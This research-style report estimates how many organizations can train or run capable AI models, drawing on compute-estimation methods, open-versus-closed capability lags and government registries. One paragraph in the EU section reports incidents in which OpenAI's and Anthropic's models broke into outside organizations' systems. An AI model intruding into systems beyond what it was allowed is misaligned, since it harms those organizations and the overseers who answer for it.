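Other researchers fit one statistical model to all the data. For this they need a measure of capability that outlasts individual benchmarks, which often become too easy within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, chosen so that

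score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

matches the observed scores as closely as possible. Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues obtained rates of efficiency improvement that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. This approach depends on its assumptions. An earlier study by one of the same researchers treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

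Small actors may also benefit less than average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If improvements generally help large training runs more than small ones, g is lower for modest capabilities than for advanced ones. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale to which the study extrapolates.

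For counting actors, g = 3 is a cautious choice and g = 10 is defensible. With a = 1, 20 able actors become 540 after three years if g = 3, and 20,000 if g = 10.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

The formula assumes that each actor pays for a whole training run, but many can fine-tune a published model instead. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the original compute, so with a = 1, a hundred times as many actors could afford to fine-tune a published model as could afford to train it.

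Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from worked answers instead of finding the same patterns in vast amounts of raw text, and somebody else has already paid to train the teacher. In an early demonstration described by Epoch AI, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a narrow model, far weaker than today's.

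More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model as a teacher for Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI lists the original Qwen model at 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the distilled version, released in January 2025, at 62%. Four months later, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many, scored 61%.

A closed model can also serve as a teacher. Some customers can become able actors by collecting its answers and using them to train a student model, unless the developer notices and closes their accounts. The student must still start from a reasonably strong model, and it can do well on the kinds of questions it was trained on while lacking the teacher's breadth.

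Distillation may account for part of the fall in training costs. Epoch AI thinks better data, including text generated by other models, explains much of the measured progress. Multiplying g by a further saving for distillation could therefore count the same improvement twice.

Safeguards do little to limit the number of able actors once weights are public, because removing them is cheap compared with training.

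### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of actors able to run it rises all at once. The time between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open one therefore indicates roughly when that increase will happen.

To measure this lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as caught up if it was ahead in at least 5% of them. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. The average lag was six months when the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

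Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, chose different benchmarks for each period, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. They measured how long open models took to match particular closed ones. Their latest period covers agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming and web research. CAISI places models on a common scale much like that of Ho and colleagues.

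| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Many benchmarks | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
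| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so its latest figure is shorter. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period, but they base this on only three periods. Epoch AI found that the average lag had grown slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

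Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train models for those tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest that public benchmarks understate the gap. The model scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 42% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This may be partly because GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate strong models.

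Comparisons with released models also leave out any models that closed developers haven't released. The lag for a new capability can also differ from the typical lag. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models on cyber tests. Six months is a reasonable lag to plan for with most capabilities, but a year would not be surprising for the most dangerous ones.

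### What runs on one graphics card

Many able actors need a model that fits on hardware they already own. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared leading closed models with open models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, and found that the open models lagged by 6 to 12 months across four measures of performance. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier.

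Small models have kept improving since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model able to run on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index in the two years to May 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that Qwen3.8-27B later scored 52 on that index, one point more than GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model released two months earlier. Models for home use are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter. At that size, 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

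If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, as CAISI judged, then a single card in August 2026 could run a model roughly equal to the best closed models of December 2025. That eight-month lag would be within the range Epoch AI found a year earlier. But this estimate combines two different sets of tests, and a one-point difference on an index of public benchmarks is weak evidence that the small model is as useful in practice. Qwen3.8-27B also needed 160 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for its class, so it saves memory partly by running for longer.

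The largest open models are already too big for home computers, and they are still growing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about a hundred times the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

### Rising frontier costs, running costs and scarce staff

Training a model to any fixed capability may be getting cheaper, but competing at the frontier is getting much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If the cost of matching the leaders rises fourfold a year while other budgets stay the same, then with a = 1 the number of actors able to keep up falls by three quarters each year. The access effect can still hold,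 because the group at the frontier can shrink while the number of actors able to train last year's best model grows. Kumar and Manning's forecasts of model counts similarly depend on whether the threshold is fixed or relative.

Running a strong model costs less, but the expense can add up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared past and current prices for running models on benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from better hardware and competition between sellers. Agents push costs back up because they use many more tokens per task. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily afford that,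 but a teenager might be able to pay for only one or two attacks.

Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply, which should keep prices from falling as quickly as efficiency improves. In the terms of Murray and colleagues' model of cyber risk, these costs limit the number of attempts each attacker makes more than the number of attackers. They would limit the number of able actors only if a capability took an enormous amount of computing to use. Barnett notes that if models become dangerous only when they run for very long periods, running them that way may be feasible only on large clusters.

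The need for skilled staff is the best reason to doubt that the number of actors able to train strong models grows as fast as g^a. Large training runs are hard engineering problems, and leading developers can attract the best researchers. These developers have also become more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues observe that such methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, so it takes longer for outsiders to benefit from them.

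A shortage of skilled staff slows growth in N only if actors with smaller budgets are less likely to have enough of them. If one in ten actors with enough money also has the staff, regardless of budget, N is a tenth as large but grows at the same rate. If instead the share with enough staff halves each time the budget falls tenfold, then with a = 1 and g = 3 the number of able actors grows about 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold, reaching about 200 after three years instead of 540. The effect is weaker for fine-tuning, which takes less expertise, and weaker still for running a finished model. It would also fade if AI systems took over much of the research, because an actor could then replace scarce experts with more computing power.

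## Counting models above a compute threshold

Nobody can look up what every organization could spend on training, but developers announce many of the models they train. Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of these models, with more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950. The entries above a compute threshold show which organizations have already trained a model at that scale. To count these entries, Epoch AI needs to know each model's training compute, which leading developers often keep secret.

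### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

If a developer reports the training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token counts once each time the model processes it in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The largest Llama 3.1 model from Meta has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part enters the formula.

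If the size of the model or its dataset is unknown, the hardware may be enough:

training compute = chips × time × rated speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, its 2020 model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a rated speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

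When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by withholding models' known compute figures, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra calculation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

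Each database entry has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true value probably lies between about 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^27, a range that includes both 10^25 and 10^26.

### Known models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

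In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

Eight of the 33 models have no numerical compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Five developers (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia) are on the list only for models between 1.0 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of these estimates use details that the developers published, but if all five companies' figures were about twice the true values, only seven developers would remain. The count could also be too low, because Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold.

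A table that Epoch AI published in August 2026 gives estimates for three later models above 10^25: xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26), GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Adding them brings the count to 36 models from 13 developers. Only two of the 36, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, have a current estimate above 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was on the 2025 list at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI has since removed that speculative figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

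These totals are almost certainly too low. The August table leaves training compute blank for nearly every closed model released after GPT-5.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast divides the total compute available for training among models. Its median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from the largest training run of each year. The size of that run depends on how much the developer invests in hardware, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how long training lasts. In the median scenario the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and its cluster of chips costs $200 billion by 2030.

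The other three inputs determine how many models come close to that size. They are the number of notable models released each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of compute across models from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI draws each year's models at random from this spread and counts those above the threshold. Starting the historical data in 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

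Epoch AI also built a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off once the clusters under construction are finished, and an aggressive one with a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030. The table compares the forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Running total at the start of | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch AI, conservative | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
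| 2026 | 7 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 24 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2028 | 47 | – | 80 | – |
| 2029 | 81 | – | – | – |
| 2030 | – | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median is higher at every date the two forecasts share, even though it counts only notable models.

Both forecasts rise quickly because the threshold stays still while the largest run grows. Let R be the compute of the largest run, T the threshold, and n(k) the number of new models a year within k factors of ten of the largest. The number of new models above the threshold is then

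n(log10(R/T)).

If R grows fivefold a year and T stays fixed, log10(R/T) increases by 0.7 a year, so the threshold covers more and more of the smaller models, which are more numerous. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold is always a tenth of the largest run. That keeps k at 1, so the count stays at n(1) unless the concentration of compute among the leaders changes. Kumar and Manning's median is 14 to 16 new models a year.

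The concentration of training compute may well change. Epoch AI projects that the number of models in 2030 trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest will be 3 in its conservative scenario, 11 in its median scenario and 56 in its aggressive scenario. The historical trend is too weak to choose between these scenarios with confidence. A moving threshold therefore makes a regulator's caseload more predictable only if a few developers continue to spend far more than everyone else.

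### What 2026 brought

Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 7 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 and about 30 for the same dates. Only two models are currently estimated to exceed that threshold, so by the known figures both forecasts were much too high.

But the missing estimates could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's table gives no compute figure for at least 17 full-size closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta released between August 2025 and June 2026. If each came from its own training run above 10^26, the total by mid-2026 would be 19, roughly on course for Kumar and Manning's 24. That is an upper limit for this group, because some of the models are probably further-trained versions of the same base model. Claude Opus alone went through versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7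 and 4.8 in about six months. If each company trained only one or two new base models in that time, the total would be closer to ten, as in Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

Some evidence suggests that growth did slow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts reports from late 2024 that companies were getting too little from ever larger initial training runs, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports that the number of notable models fell in 2025, while Epoch AI's median scenario assumed growth of 18% a year. Part of that fall may be temporary, since smaller models can take years to gain the citations or users that make them notable.

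The forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks better. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2025 was 45 models, and by the middle of that year Epoch AI had already counted 33, or 55 including those it could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's 2026 median of 77 is impossible to check without parameter counts and dataset sizes, which Epoch AI's preferred method requires. Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold both.

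### From models to developers

Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is compatible with anything from no growth in the number of developers to an elevenfold increase. Their medians imply 40 new models in 2027 and 48 in 2028, which the 13 developers already known could supply by releasing three or four each a year. If every model after the first 36 came from a new developer, there would be 142 developers. The mid-2025 list had 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 each. That ratio would give 60 developers by the end of 2028, but there is little reason to expect it to hold.

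Measures of market concentration don't solve this problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms in an equally concentrated market. The index for the mid-2025 list is about 1,370, equivalent to about seven equal developers. That figure is useful for studying competition, but a count of able actors should include all 12 developers, because Nvidia's single model is enough to show that it can train at this scale.

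The number of models a leading developer releases also depends more on its choices than on its capacity. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has about as much computing power as 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 30 to 50% utilization, the whole data center could perform 10^25 FLOP in 8 to 13 hours. A company with access to that much compute could release many more models above the threshold than it does, and each would raise the count of models without raising the number of actors able to train one.

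Fine-tuning adds actors without adding models to the count. In its forecast, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This keeps the database manageable, but many firms can build on one open-weight model without being listed as developers of a new one. Several organizations can also share a single entry, as Z.ai and Tsinghua University do for GLM-4.6.

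Products are an even less reliable guide. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the writing services YouChat and rytr used OpenAI's models through its interface. They could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT did the same or had its own model. A company that only buys access to a closed model is not an able actor, but from outside it can look much like one that has trained its own.

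### Models that the database misses

The undercount is larger for smaller models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, a scale that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to reach in late 2023. Of these, 156 met its notability criteria, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. The notability rule and undisclosed compute therefore each reduce the count by about a factor of two. Because Epoch AI's forecast extrapolates from models like those 84, it warns that the true total well below the frontier could easily be four times as high.

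The figure of 324 includes only the models Epoch AI had found. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models at this scale and identified another 86 possible ones. A student's *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report* later reported about 491 entries in Epoch AI's file of large-scale models. Some of the increase is due to better searching.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the notability rule as of June 2026. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognized task, or historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff may add other models they consider equally notable.

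The cost test gets stricter as frontier models become more expensive, so a $2 million model no longer passes once another model has cost more than $200 million. The rule is sensible for studying progress at the frontier, but it works poorly for counting capable actors. A newcomer's first large model is likely to be well behind the leaders and have few citations and users, so it may not qualify as notable even if it exceeds the relevant compute threshold.

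The search can also miss models. Rahman and colleagues checked benchmark leaderboards, collections of research papers and models on Hugging Face with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also searched the web in 15 languages other than English, and found many models they hadn't known about by searching in Chinese. These methods work poorly for software sold to businesses, such as cybersecurity products, because its makers rarely publish technical details. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days, but others can take months.

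No search of public sources will find a model whose existence is secret. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become public, though sometimes well after training. A secret model changes the count of actors only if its developer is otherwise unknown. A military laboratory's first large model would add a developer, but another unannounced model from OpenAI would not. Rahman and colleagues wrote that finding out how many organizations can create such models, or which ones, would be useful but was beyond the scope of their work.

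### Why compute is an imperfect stand-in for danger

Even if Epoch AI had an exact compute figure for every model, a compute threshold would still have to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and keep doing so as the technology changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the assumptions behind the European threshold, along with reliable measurement or reporting.

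Recent models fit the second assumption badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7, GPT-5 150.0 and Grok 4 147.1, differences well within the margins of error. DeepSeek's model is newer and benefits from better methods. A count of models above the threshold would still include Grok 4 and GPT-5 but leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores about the same and which anyone can download.

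A compute threshold also doesn't separate models by purpose. The mid-2025 list of 33 includes three video generators (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3). Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a specialized model that could help design a toxin would not have been on the list.

A developer can also use less compute in training and more when the model runs. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at greater length or makes many attempts. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below both thresholds. Each use would take more compute, which matters much more to an attacker who wants to make thousands of attempts than to one who needs to succeed only once.

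*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that frontier capabilities will eventually become available to actors with little money. In its model, returns to additional compute diminish, so very large models lose much of their advantage over modest ones. If this is right, a count of models above any high threshold will include a smaller and smaller share of the actors with dangerous capabilities. The evidence on open-weight models does not yet clearly show this trend, since measures differ on whether their lag behind closed models is shrinking.

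Regulators use compute anyway because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses other possible thresholds, including development cost and the number of commercial users, and recommends choosing whichever suits the purpose of the rule. Neither would help much in finding dangerous actors, because cost has the same weaknesses as compute and a threshold based on users would miss a model that its developer runs in private.

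## Registries and duties to notify governments

Governments, unlike outside researchers, can order a developer to reveal what it has trained. A registry is an official list built from what developers or service providers must report to a government. It could supply the compute figures that Epoch AI's database lacks for most recent closed models. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published such a list for the most capable models, although EU law requires one. The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. China publishes a long list of AI services, but it contains little information about how dangerous the underlying models are.

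### The European Union's notification duty

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or pays someone else to, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video, though some models that meet these criteria may not qualify and some that don't meet them may. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Providers at this level do not have to announce themselves, so the rule does not produce a count of them.

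The duty to notify starts at 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and classifies it as a model "with systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure as it stood in July 2026:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
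- The provider may argue in its notification that this particular model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category.
- The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It can do this for a model below the threshold, or for one that its provider failed to report.
- A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new reasons.

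Developers usually plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so the duty to notify can begin well before the model is finished.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. Neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the start of enforcement on 2 August, including new complaint channels and scientific advisers, but gives no number of notified models.

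A list of every known model above 10^25 FLOP would have at least 36 entries from 13 developers, but the official list could easily be shorter. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and that grace period probably covers most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025. The list would also omit models that nobody offers in the EU. But it could also include many models that Epoch AI's database does not place above the threshold, because providers know the training compute of recent closed models that Epoch AI cannot estimate.

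### The first information requests

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September, a date that probably comes from a press briefing. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing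 that day.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. European Commissioner Virkkunen described two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the "most advanced" models and concerned protection against theft, access for outside testers and monitoring of how people use the models. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright, so the figure is not a count of companies with dangerous models.

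So the 30 or more companies are mainly ones the Commission still wanted answers from. Virkkunen said some providers got no security questions because they had been in close contact with the Commission for months. A count based on these requests would leave out a cooperative company with a very capable model and include an uncooperative one whose model poses little danger. The number of companies that received the security questions would be more useful, but the Commission has not released it. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, so the AI Office must have at least a working list of those providers.

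The names of the recipients are not public either. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. But Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. In October it confirmed requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says these concerned two incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organizations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both for more detail, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU.

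### Reporting duties in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer than the European rules to a register of actors able to train dangerous AI systems. It required companies to tell the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it, along with its location and total computing power. The duty applied whether or not the developer planned to release the model, so it covered models that a rule based on sales may miss. The lower biological threshold could also have covered specialized models that fall below general thresholds.

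In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. It would have covered training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training, and at 40% utilization it could complete a 10^26 run in about a month. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

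That estimate is the closest thing to an official American count of able actors, but nobody tested it, because the department never finalized the rule and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. It also combined companies that train models with companies that own clusters. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could have been counted without ever training a model, though this report's definition of an able actor would include it if it also had the necessary staff.

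State laws have replaced part of the federal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All of these developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents. A "large" developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The office can therefore learn who the large developers are, but the law does not require it to publish a list.

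Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's law, and it now uses similar thresholds. It is the closest thing to a state register, because large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. There are no filings to count yet. Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Huxiu notes that the Illinois law lists development itself as a trigger and requires annual audits by outside firms, but that in both Illinois and California the main disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model.

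Congress may override these laws. Mills describes a draft House bill, circulated in June 2026, that would override state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. A separate Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it.

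### China's public filings and South Korea's threshold

China has the largest official list. Since August 2023, anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the name of each service and the company behind it. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Applications that simply connect to an already filed model need only a simpler local registration, and the regulator counts them separately.

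The count of more than 700 filings does not measure how many organizations can train a powerful model. The assessment mainly checks whether a service produces banned content, and there is no minimum amount of compute. A customer-service chatbot built on a small open-weight model may have its own entry, and one company can file several services. The rules also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory that trains a model only for its own research would be missing from the registry, however capable the model was.

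Still, many of the companies on the list must be able to run a language model, and probably to fine-tune one, so the list is a rare official source on the larger groups of actors who modify and run models. To count these actors, a researcher would have to merge entries from the same company and find out which services run on the company's own or rented chips and which depend on another company's servers.

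South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. When the law took effect, officials reportedly knew of no domestic model that qualified. That count may well have been correct, but South Korea has capable developers below the threshold, such as LG, which developed EXAONE 4.0 32B.

### Why the official numbers differ

| Source | Number | What it counts | Who is included |
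|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of models with systemic risk | None public | Models | Above 10^25 FLOP or designated, and on the EU market |
| EU information requests, August 2026 | More than 30 | Companies | Selected providers of general-purpose models |
| US Commerce Department estimate, 2024 | At most 15 | Companies | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster |
| California and New York laws | None public | Developers | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
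| Chinese filings, end of 2025 | More than 700 | Services | Offered to the public in mainland China |
| South Korea, January 2026 | No domestic model known | Models | Above 10^26 FLOP |

The Chinese total is about 50 times the American estimate, mostly because the Chinese list has no compute threshold and counts services. The choice of threshold makes a large difference even when the unit is the same. Moving from the European threshold to the Californian one would remove about two thirds of the models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026.

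A revenue test excludes a different set of developers, those with low revenue. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue doesn't reliably indicate what a company can train. A new company with no product and several billion dollars from investors could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties that California reserves for large developers. It would remain a frontier developer under the law, but it might have nothing to report if it released nothing and had no serious incident.

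Adding up the official numbers would count some actors several times, because the lists overlap. A Chinese company could file five services at home, offer one model in Europe and receive a request from the AI Office. To combine the lists, governments would need to share the names of the companies behind the entries and trace each one to its parent company.

### Who can stay off a register

The European notification rule relies on developers to report how much compute they used. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is only 3% below the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Outside estimates can easily be off by that much, so only DeepSeek can know which side of the threshold its model is on. There is no evidence that DeepSeek deliberately stayed just below the threshold, but another developer could do so by stopping a training run slightly early.

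The Commission can designate models below the threshold. This power would work well for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download and test, but badly for a model that its developer keeps private, because the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists.

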